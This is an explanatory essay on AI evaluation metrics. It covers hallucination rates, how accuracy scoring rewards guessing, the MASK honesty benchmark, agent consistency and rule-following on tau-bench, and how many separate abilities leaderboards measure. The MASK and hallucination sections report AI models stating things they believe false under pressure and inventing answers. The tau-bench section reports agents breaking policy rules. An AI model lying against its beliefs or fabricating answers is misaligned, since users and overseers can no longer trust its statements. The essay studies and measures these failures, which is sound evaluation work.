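Suppose someone asks a museum's chatbot when the town's bridge opened. If it doesn't know the year, it can say so or make one up. Researchers call the made-up answer a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. If it does know the year, it may still give a different one because its instructions push it to, perhaps to suit an anniversary campaign. Headline accuracy counts only right answers, so it treats admitting ignorance, inventing an answer and lying as the same failure.

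### Answering without knowing

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave 36 models 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. The models had no web search. Their instructions said that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and Jackson and colleagues calculated two scores besides accuracy:

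hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions.

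The table gives these figures for four models at launch. The last three columns are calculated from the first two. "Answers given" excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | about 0 |
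| Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but their hallucination rates differed by 17 points. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index of the 36 models, although it was less accurate than either. Among models with public weights, accuracy rose clearly with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

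### What a low hallucination rate can hide

Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table because it answered far fewer questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5, so the low rate doesn't make its answers more trustworthy. Answering less often does help users who would otherwise have received a wrong answer.

The hallucination rate can also rise as a model learns more. Suppose model T answers 50 of 100 questions, model U answers 90, and both get 90% of their answers right. T gives 5 wrong answers among the 55 questions it doesn't get right, a rate of 9%. U gives 9 among 19, a rate of 47%. U's rate is about five times as high, although its answers are just as reliable and it answers far more questions.

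GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026). Its hallucination rate was five points higher than GPT-5's, but it answered 37% of all questions wrongly, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero. Its score on the index is also 0, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch.

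The index also depends on how heavily it penalises a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues subtract a full point, and suggest that a later version might subtract half a point. At a full point, Haiku scores −6 and GPT-5 scores −10, but at half a point GPT-5 leads by 14 to 5. The order changes at a penalty of about 0.83, so GPT-5 suits a buyer who can easily catch most errors, and Haiku suits one for whom an error does more harm than a right answer does good.

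Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the share of non-correct responses that were not hallucinations has a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would therefore get a third of the points available for this test. A leaderboard could avoid most of these problems by reporting accuracy alongside the share of all questions answered wrongly.

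### The leaders in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a harder version of the test that drops the questions that had become too easy. Its index is now called the net score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, at 68%, and has a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong.

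Accuracy and hallucination rate still seem only loosely related, at least among the leaders. The three most accurate entries are all Anthropic models, while the three lowest hallucination rates belong to two Google models and Command A+. But six entries are too few to establish a correlation for the whole leaderboard.

Hallucination rates can change quickly within one company. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. About a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon was only slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate was 11%. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. The questions had also changed by then, but a fall this large probably reflects a deliberate change in training.

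The choice of questions also explains little of the difference in net score between models. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination partly to pretraining. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns, so it must have learned the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to invent at least 20% of birthdays. A finished model could instead say that it doesn't know, but they argue that accuracy scores discourage this.

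On most tests, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, a guess earns p points on average. Guessing is therefore never worse than declining and almost always better, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

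OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above the other model, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. By the AA-Omniscience formula, o4-mini's hallucination rate is 99%, and the other model's is 33%.

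Guessing therefore tends to make accuracy and hallucination rate rise together. Suppose two models each know the answers to 30 of 100 questions and would guess 10% of the rest correctly. If one always guesses when it doesn't know and the other always declines, the first has an accuracy of 37% and a hallucination rate of 100%, and the second has 30% and 0%. Both models know the same amount, so the seven-point difference in accuracy comes only from guessing. Across a panel of models, the relationship between the two scores will depend on how much the models differ in knowledge and in willingness to guess.

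The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. At launch, hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from 26% to 81% among just the four models in the table above, although all four come from companies whose models compete on the same accuracy leaderboards. Developers evidently respond differently to the incentive.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering then earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

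The AA-Omniscience index deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. The index's instructions don't mention this threshold. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will score lower than one that answers at 60%, even if both know exactly when they are likely to be wrong. Stating the threshold would remove the ambiguity about when to answer.

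They also doubt that separate hallucination tests can solve the problem, because developers will keep optimising for the many tests that reward guessing. They would rather change how the main tests are scored. That is a good argument about developers' incentives, but it doesn't make a hallucination column less useful to someone choosing a model today.

### Saying one thing and believing another

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure may still say something it "knows" to be false. Tests such as TruthfulQA, which mostly measure knowledge, can't detect this. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model states with what it appears to believe. It shares some authors with *Safetywashing*.

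The test has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It works in three steps.

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. For example, it may ask the model to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or to supply invented statistics.
2. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions approach it indirectly. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
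3. A second model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares them.

The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. If it avoids the question or has no consistent belief, the example does not count as a lie. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of examples on which the model lies, and accuracy is the share on which its belief is true.

Two checks suggest the method mostly works. On 150 examples, results based on human labels matched the automatic results 86.4% of the time. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched the test's results 83.6% of the time.

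A model can become more honest without knowing more. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points, though both still lied often. Running each prompt only once also understates how many examples a model will lie on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples in a single run, but on 42.1% at least once in ten runs.

### Whether larger models lie more

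Ren and colleagues compared the scores of 27 models with the amount of computation used to train them. Accuracy rose with computation (Spearman correlation 87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%).

The negative correlation depends heavily on the smallest models. A model can lie only about facts on which it has a belief, and small models often have none. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model in the results, told the truth on 13.9% of examples and lied on 13.1%. On the other 73%, it either avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Its lie rate was the lowest in the panel, which gave it the best honesty score, 86.9%. Accuracy and lying are therefore linked by construction, since a model needs a belief for either.

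Across all 32 models in the full results, accuracy and the rate of lying have a correlation of 0.70. Among the 21 models with accuracies above 60%, the correlation is −0.13, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. For these models, accuracy barely predicts lying. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B have nearly the same accuracy, 72.5% and 72.1%, but Grok 2 lied on 63% of examples and Llama on 28%.

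Ren and colleagues tested the same concern by leaving out examples where the model had no belief. The correlation between honesty and computation weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared when they counted an example as a lie if the model lied in any of ten runs. In a post introducing *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers therefore say they are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale, not that it falls.

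In a comment on *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed leaving out evasions and counting only honest statements and lies. By that measure, the correlation between accuracy and lying across the 32 models drops from 0.70 to 0.54. This is fairer to large models, but a model that avoids most questions is scored only on the few it answers.

AA-Omniscience and MASK add information beyond accuracy because they measure what a model does when it lacks an answer and what it does when someone wants a false one. Of their scores, only the AA-Omniscience index rewards correct answers, but what a model knows still determines which questions enter the calculation. A benchmark designer can limit this effect by reporting, beside the score, how many questions each model answered and how many facts it had a belief about.

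### Honesty scores from 2026

More recent results fit the view that honesty doesn't follow from capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment using the MASK method, in which models from different families differed widely in honesty despite similar size and accuracy, and better reasoning did not ensure honesty.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and about 45% for the other models tested. Scores were lower when testers graded only the final response, without the visible reasoning before it, so a leaderboard needs to state whether its scores cover that reasoning.

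On AA-Omniscience, gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as Claude 4.5 Haiku but hallucinated much more. It rarely contradicted its beliefs under pressure but often made up answers when it lacked the relevant knowledge. A single "truthfulness" column would hide the difference between these two behaviors.

There is less evidence about the newest models. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that MASK scores have been published for only a few of the leading models released since the original study. Until more are published, it is unknown whether honesty and capability are correlated positively, negatively or hardly at all among current leaders.

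## Are more accurate agents also more dependable?

Unlike a chatbot, an agent may act on its mistakes, for example by booking a flight for a date it made up. Anyone who hands work to an agent needs to know how often it succeeds and whether it will succeed again on a task it has completed once.

An accuracy score from a single run answers only the first of these questions. Suppose one agent, the steady one, always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the other half. Another, the erratic one, has an even chance on every task. Both have a headline accuracy of 50%, and they look different only if the tester repeats the tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability p, its chances over k independent runs are:

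success at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success every time = p^k

| Agent | Accuracy in one run | Tasks solved at least once in five runs | Tasks solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 97% | 3% |

The Working Prototype's *build for reliability* gives early results from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. On its retail tasks, the best agents succeeded less than 50% of the time in a single run, and they succeeded in all eight runs on less than 25% of the tasks.

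The share of tasks an agent solves on every attempt is useful, but it partly measures accuracy. It can never be higher than accuracy, so an agent with low accuracy scores badly even if it is consistent. A measure of dependability alone has to score consistent failure the same as consistent success.

### A consistency score that ignores success

Rabanser and colleagues designed such a score. They run each task several times and call the share of successful runs p. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives:

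consistency on one task = 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is its success rate on a task. The steady agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The erratic agent succeeds in half its runs on every task, so its consistency is 0. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five on every task scores 0.36.

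An earlier preprint of the study used the wrong formula for this calculation. The version presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026 corrects it, so consistency figures that other writers took from the preprint may be out of date.

Even the corrected score depends partly on accuracy. At a given accuracy, consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and that minimum is (2 × accuracy − 1)².

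| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 97% | 0.88 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

An agent's consistency has to approach 1 as its success rate approaches either 0% or 100%. Consistency can add the most information about agents of middling accuracy, because their accuracy puts almost no limit on it.

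Testing an agent over only a few runs also makes it look more consistent than it is. The erratic agent's true consistency is 0, but its measured consistency would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three, because a few runs can all give the same result by luck.

### Fifteen models, run again and again

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first benchmark was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

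The study ran the agent on each task five times. It set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Results still varied between runs, since rounding and server load can change a model's output even at that setting. Deployed agents often run at higher temperatures, so the study may overestimate their consistency.

The twelve scores fall into four groups. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Two pages of the Princeton project's dashboard, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, list the scores for an OpenAI model from December 2025 and a small Anthropic model from March 2024. GPT-5.2's accuracy is 60.3% and Haiku's is 20.5%.

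| Group | What the score measures | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result in every run | 0.795 | 0.761 |
| Consistency | Same mix of actions | 0.857 | 0.760 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 0.754 | 0.613 |
| Consistency | Similar cost and time | 0.811 | 0.783 |
| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness | Share kept when data formats change | 0.894 | 0.938 |
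| Robustness | Share kept when the request is reworded | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Predictability | Calibration (1 minus calibration error) | 0.728 | 0.329 |
| Predictability | Discrimination (higher confidence in successes than in failures) | 0.567 | 0.411 |
| Predictability | 1 minus the Brier score | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Safety | Tasks without a broken rule | 0.949 | 0.359 |
| Safety | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.375 | 0.300 |

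Overall reliability rose slightly, mostly because of moderate gains on τ-bench, and hardly improved on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably. Outcome consistency stayed low. Discrimination improved little overall and got worse on GAIA for some of the newest models. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order, as the table shows for both agents.

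causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a software vendor's blog post, puts the yearly gain on GAIA at about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability. Those figures come from the preprint with 14 models. The sevenfold difference is also partly a matter of scale. On τ-bench, Haiku fails four tasks in five and still has an overall reliability of 0.70, so later models have much less room to improve on reliability than on accuracy.

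### Why a weak agent can look consistent

Haiku is a third as accurate as GPT-5.2 but almost as consistent. The dashboard's figures for both agents exactly match three runs of each task and can't come from five. With three runs, GPT-5.2 got the same result every time on 20 of the 26 tasks, and Haiku did on 19. GPT-5.2 must have solved 12 or 13 of its 20 every time, while Haiku solved at most three of its 19 every time and failed at least 16 every time.

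Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation for at least some of the pattern is that models can be consistent by failing every time. They also suggest this for GAIA's harder questions, where some models became more consistent as they became less accurate.

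One can allow for this by measuring where an agent's consistency falls between the lowest value its accuracy permits and the maximum of 1. That lowest value is 0.35 for Haiku and 0.04 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is 79% of the way from its minimum to 1 and Haiku is 63%, so GPT-5.2, the more accurate agent, leads by more than the raw scores show. The size of the lead is still uncertain, because a single task can change outcome consistency on this benchmark by about 0.03.

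### How much of the total is accuracy?

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. GPT-5.2 scores 0.81 and Haiku 0.70. Predictability accounts for nearly the whole gap, since GPT-5.2's small lead on consistency and Haiku's small lead on robustness cancel out.

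Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score to measure predictability in their reliability total, and it follows accuracy closely when models differ a lot in ability. A third of the total therefore has accuracy built into it. This weakens their claim that the scores are independent of accuracy, but it strengthens their main finding. If reliability rose only slightly even with accuracy built into a third of the total, the other parts must have improved even less.

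The calibration scores have the same problem on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues found every agent severely overconfident on this benchmark, so calibration error is roughly average confidence minus accuracy, as on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.2's calibration error is 27.2 points and Haiku's is 67.1. Adding each agent's accuracy gives 87.5 and 87.6, so both seem to have claimed about 87.5% confidence on average. The newer GPT-5.2 looks better calibrated because it is right more often.

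That can't explain all the progress in calibration. On GAIA, agents were much better calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. But discrimination is the better guide to whether an agent can recognise its own failures, and agents did poorly on it. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at picking out the tasks they had solved. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

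The robustness scores depend on very few successes. Haiku's 0.938 for changed data formats is the score an agent gets by losing one of 16 successes. GPT-5.2 lost about five of its 47. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain the difference between the two scores.

Almost every model scores near 1 on handling tool failures, probably because few failures reach the agent. The protocol makes 20% of calls fail, but according to the published pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before the agent sees an error. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore reach the agent as failures. Rewording the request separates the models better, especially on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can start a completely different search.

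Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of its attempts and GPT-5.2 on 5%. The most capable models from each company generally followed the rules best. This is probably partly because the most common violation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, also tends to leave the database in the wrong state and fail the task. A buyer would still want to see compliance reported separately, because accuracy alone wouldn't show that an agent that fails 40% of its tasks but breaks a rule on 5% can be useful under supervision.

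Errors in a benchmark affect some of these scores more than others. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty tasks, accuracy and calibration rose for almost every agent, but consistency did not reliably improve. A wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. It has less effect on consistency, because an agent that solves such a task the same way each time is marked wrong each time, which still counts as consistent.

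### Does dependability take care of itself at the top?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for a separate reliability score because today's agents are still far from perfect. They concede that a perfect agent wouldn't need one, just as a classifier that makes no mistakes can't make more of them for one group than for another.

The reply is clearly right for an agent with 60% accuracy, whose consistency could be almost anything. At 97% accuracy, consistency must be between 0.88 and 1, so a leaderboard column for it would show little difference between agents. But the consistency score understates the remaining differences for users, who care about repeated success. For example, two agents can both have 97% accuracy when one always fails the same 3% of tasks and the other has a 3% chance of failing any task.

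| Runs of each task | Tasks the steady agent always solves | Tasks the erratic agent always solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 97% | 89% |
| 16 | 97% | 61% |
| 100 | 97% | 5% |

The difference between the two agents grows with use, so the accuracy at which measuring dependability separately becomes redundant depends on how often the agent will repeat the work. An accuracy of 97% may be close enough to perfect for an assistant that someone consults once, but not for one that processes the same form a hundred times a month.

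### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Language models already score close to the maximum on simple questions, so these questions are a good test of the objection. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations on its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues used single questions instead of agent tasks so that the results would depend on the model alone and not on its tools.

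The study tested 18 models. The strictest score requires a model to be right consistently over repeated tries and across the variations in a family.

| Score | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Family solved at least once in repeated tries | 100% |
| Family solved consistently | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

The result supports Rabanser and colleagues on the level of performance. A buyer who saw 97% accuracy and assumed the model could answer simple questions unsupervised would be wrong about roughly one family of questions in seven.

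But a fall of that size is mostly what we would expect from the model's accuracy. A model with a 97% chance of answering correctly on every try gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. To show that a model is unusually undependable, researchers need to compare its strict score with the one its accuracy implies, as Taori and colleagues do for shifted data.

### A new ranking or only a lower score?

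Whether the strict score changes the ranking depends on which score it replaces. If one success in several tries is enough, the leading models are practically tied. Kelly and colleagues plot 12 of the 18 models, and all 12 solved between 98.5% and 100% of the families under that rule. When the same models had to be consistent, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A leaderboard that required only one success in several tries would hide nearly all of the difference between a good small model and a bad one.

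The strict score seems to widen the gaps between models more than it changes their order. The five best models are two points apart on a single try and 12 points apart on the strict score. If errors fell at random, models with accuracies of 98% and 96% would get four answers in a row right 92% and 85% of the time, so the small difference in accuracy explains much of the wider gap. A less accurate model can overtake a more accurate one only if its errors are concentrated in fewer families, by enough to make up for its lower accuracy.

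The order at the top is also less certain than it looks. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With 136 families, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about six points either way, while neighbouring models among the top five are about three points apart on average. Comparisons are somewhat more precise because all the models answered the same questions, but a buyer shouldn't rely on a one-place difference.

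The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also lowers the scores. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Models would get a typical easy question wrong less often, so the 92.4% does not estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra can handle everyday requests without error.

The most useful extra information may be where the errors occur. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Users can therefore expect far fewer failures than the strict score suggests if they only need a model for text, and more if they need it to read photographs. Neither a single accuracy figure nor a single consistency figure shows this difference.

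Errors on simple questions matter more when a model works as an agent, because one task may contain many simple steps. If errors were independent, an agent with a 97% chance of getting each of 20 steps right would finish only 54% of its tasks without a mistake. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying reliabilities this way when several copies of one model work together, since the copies tend to fail on the same things. Shared failures make it more likely that every copy gets a step right, but they also make the copies poor at catching one another's mistakes. Running the complete task repeatedly measures the combined effect directly, which a table of single-question accuracies cannot do.

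## How many separate things does a whole leaderboard measure?

Comparing each extra score only with accuracy can miss overlap between the extra scores. In Hesse and colleagues' panel of image classifiers, for example, two kinds of robustness resembled each other more than either resembled accuracy. To find this overlap, researchers analyse the whole table of models and scores at once and estimate how many separate qualities the scores measure.

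### Effective dimensionality

Principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used to build their capability score, divides the variation in a table of scores among components. If the first component holds nearly all the variation, the columns are close to being copies of one another. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, turn the components' shares of the variation into a single number:

effective dimensionality = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

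Six unrelated columns with equal spreads give six components that each hold a sixth of the variation, so the result is 1 ÷ (6 × (1/6)²) = 6. If the six columns rise and fall together perfectly, one component holds all the variation and the result is 1.

Sha and Zhao applied the formula to the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, scored 4,576 models on six tests. BBH consists of hard reasoning puzzles, MATH of competition mathematics, and MuSR of reasoning problems set in short stories. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, such as a word limit. The other two are the knowledge exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The first component holds 75.6% of the variation. If the other five split the remaining 24.4% evenly, each holds 4.88%:

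1 ÷ (0.756² + 5 × 0.0488²) = 1 ÷ 0.583 = 1.7

The leaderboard's six columns contain about as much variety as two unrelated columns would. The exact figure is 1.66, and it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 in seven smaller groups of models.

The number of categories a leaderboard lists is a poor guide to how many separate things it measures. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models use software tools correctly, lists 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found that they fall into about seven groups. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects have an effective dimensionality of 1.1, and its mathematics and physics scores correlate at 0.99. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with no categories, has an effective dimensionality of 29. Random variation in right-or-wrong results inflates that last figure by creating many small components. Only about eight of BigCodeBench's components are larger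 than chance would produce, and at most three reappear when the models are split into two halves. Sha and Zhao therefore treat effective dimensionality as an upper limit on the number of separate things measured.

### Near duplicates and a fragile first place

BBH and MMLU-Pro are nearly interchangeable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. Dropping MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Dropping IFEval changes it by 0.30, more than dropping any other column, so IFEval is the hardest column to replace with the other five. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro falls to 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters, probably in part because those models' scores span a narrower range.

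Sha and Zhao also tested how much the overall winner depends on the weights in the average. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six columns. The winner changed in 38% of them, and 23 models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the winner changed in only 12% of draws. The winner under equal weights ranks 441st on MATH.

They attribute this fragility to redundancy, but six identical columns would produce the same winner under any weights. The winner changes because some columns disagree and because several models at the top are probably close together. Redundancy matters because, with equal weights, BBH and MMLU-Pro together give one quality a third of the total. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.946.

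### Two tests whose correlation changes sign

MATH and MuSR scores correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 models for which Sha and Zhao had more detailed results. Models that score higher on mathematics therefore tend to score higher on reasoning about stories across the full leaderboard, but lower within the subset.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mainly to model size. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, which pushes the correlation up in a panel that runs from tiny models to large ones. The subset contains mostly large models, so size varies less. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the signs still differ after they control for it. The partial correlation is +0.32 among the 3,502 models of known size in the full panel and −0.63 in the subset.

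They suggest that differences in training, or in how models entered the subset, explain the rest. The subset over-represents well-known models. If models can become well known by doing well on either test, the subset will leave out many that are weak on both, and this alone would lower the correlation.

The sign matters to anyone who averages the two columns. Sha and Zhao prove a limit on how well one weighted average can follow two tests whose correlation is r:

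highest correlation with both tests = √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

For BBH and MMLU-Pro the limit is 0.99, so averaging the two loses almost nothing. For MATH and MuSR in the subset it is √(0.36 ÷ 2) = 0.42, so any average of the two is a poor guide to at least one of them. Effective dimensionality doesn't distinguish these cases by sign, because reversing every correlation with one column would leave it unchanged.

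### Removing the effect of size

The BBH column is an average of many smaller tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 of these tasks using results for 4,395 models from the same leaderboard. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve recalling details from a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sport and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at 0.11.

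Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each task, predicting a model's score from its number of parameters, and correlated the parts of the scores that the curves did not explain. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others. Before the adjustment for size, Kearns found five components larger than random data would produce, and six afterward, so a single leaderboard column can hide several distinct skills.

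Kearns goes further and argues that the general ability other researchers find in benchmark scores is best explained as a stand-in for model size. The evidence for this is weaker. In a standard statistical model, one general factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. In Kearns' preferred model, which includes size and rescales the scores, the largest factor accounted for 41%. But rescaling the scores without including size also gave 41%, so the drop came from the rescaling.

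### Twelve columns on a newer leaderboard

Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead of size for the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Of the 421 configurations with enough scores to include, 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4% of the variation, which implies an effective dimensionality of about 1.6, even though the leaderboard has twice as many benchmarks as the Open LLM Leaderboard.

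The four economic benchmarks don't form a factor of their own. They include GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks, and a simulation of a bank's customer service. The standard rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than random data of the same size would produce. The main factor accounts for as much variation as 9.5 average columns, well above the 1.8 expected from random data. The next accounts for 0.9, below the expected 1.6. The result was the same after Zhu removed the effect of release date.

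Even so, with linear formulas, three factors predicted the economic benchmarks slightly better than a plain average of the other columns did. They reduced the squared error by 0.037 (plausible range 0.019 to 0.055), from about 0.23 to 0.19 on Zhu's scale, where guessing the average score for every model would give an error of 1. With two methods based on decision trees, they increased the error by 0.18 and 0.23.

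The improvement doesn't show that the economic columns add separate information, because each one was predicted partly from the other three. Most of the other benchmarks showed a similar gain, so Zhu concludes that a single index misses some structure across the whole leaderboard.

The AA-Omniscience index, the column that penalises hallucination, also behaves like an ability column. When Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, the index had a weight of 0.69 on the factor for practical work, alongside GDPval and the command-line tests, and weights below 0.15 on the factors for academic knowledge and physics. The three-factor version is exploratory, since Zhu's own rule allowed only one. The index also rewards right answers, which probably explains much of its link with the ability columns. The twelve columns did not include the hallucination rate by itself, which seemed only loosely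 related to accuracy among the leaders.

Instruction following was among the more distinct skills. When Zhu grouped the twelve benchmarks by how strongly they correlate, ten fell into one cluster. The exceptions were IFBench, which tests instruction following, and one of the customer service simulations. Sha and Zhao similarly found that IFEval, another test of instruction following, is the hardest column to replace.

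### A cybersecurity audit with one dominant component

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme figure. They ran ten models on 23 tasks from eight cybersecurity benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 95.25% of the variation, which implies an effective dimensionality of 1.1. They conclude that most tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single dimension.

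That conclusion may be too strong. Their table has a row for each task and a column for each model, and they standardised the columns before the analysis. If those columns were the models, as in the table, the 95% mostly shows that the same tasks are hard for all ten models. For example, every model scored below 9% on extracting attack techniques from reports, and between 63% and 76% on matching a software flaw to its underlying type of weakness. A gap that large between tasks would dominate the analysis even if the models ranked differently on each task.

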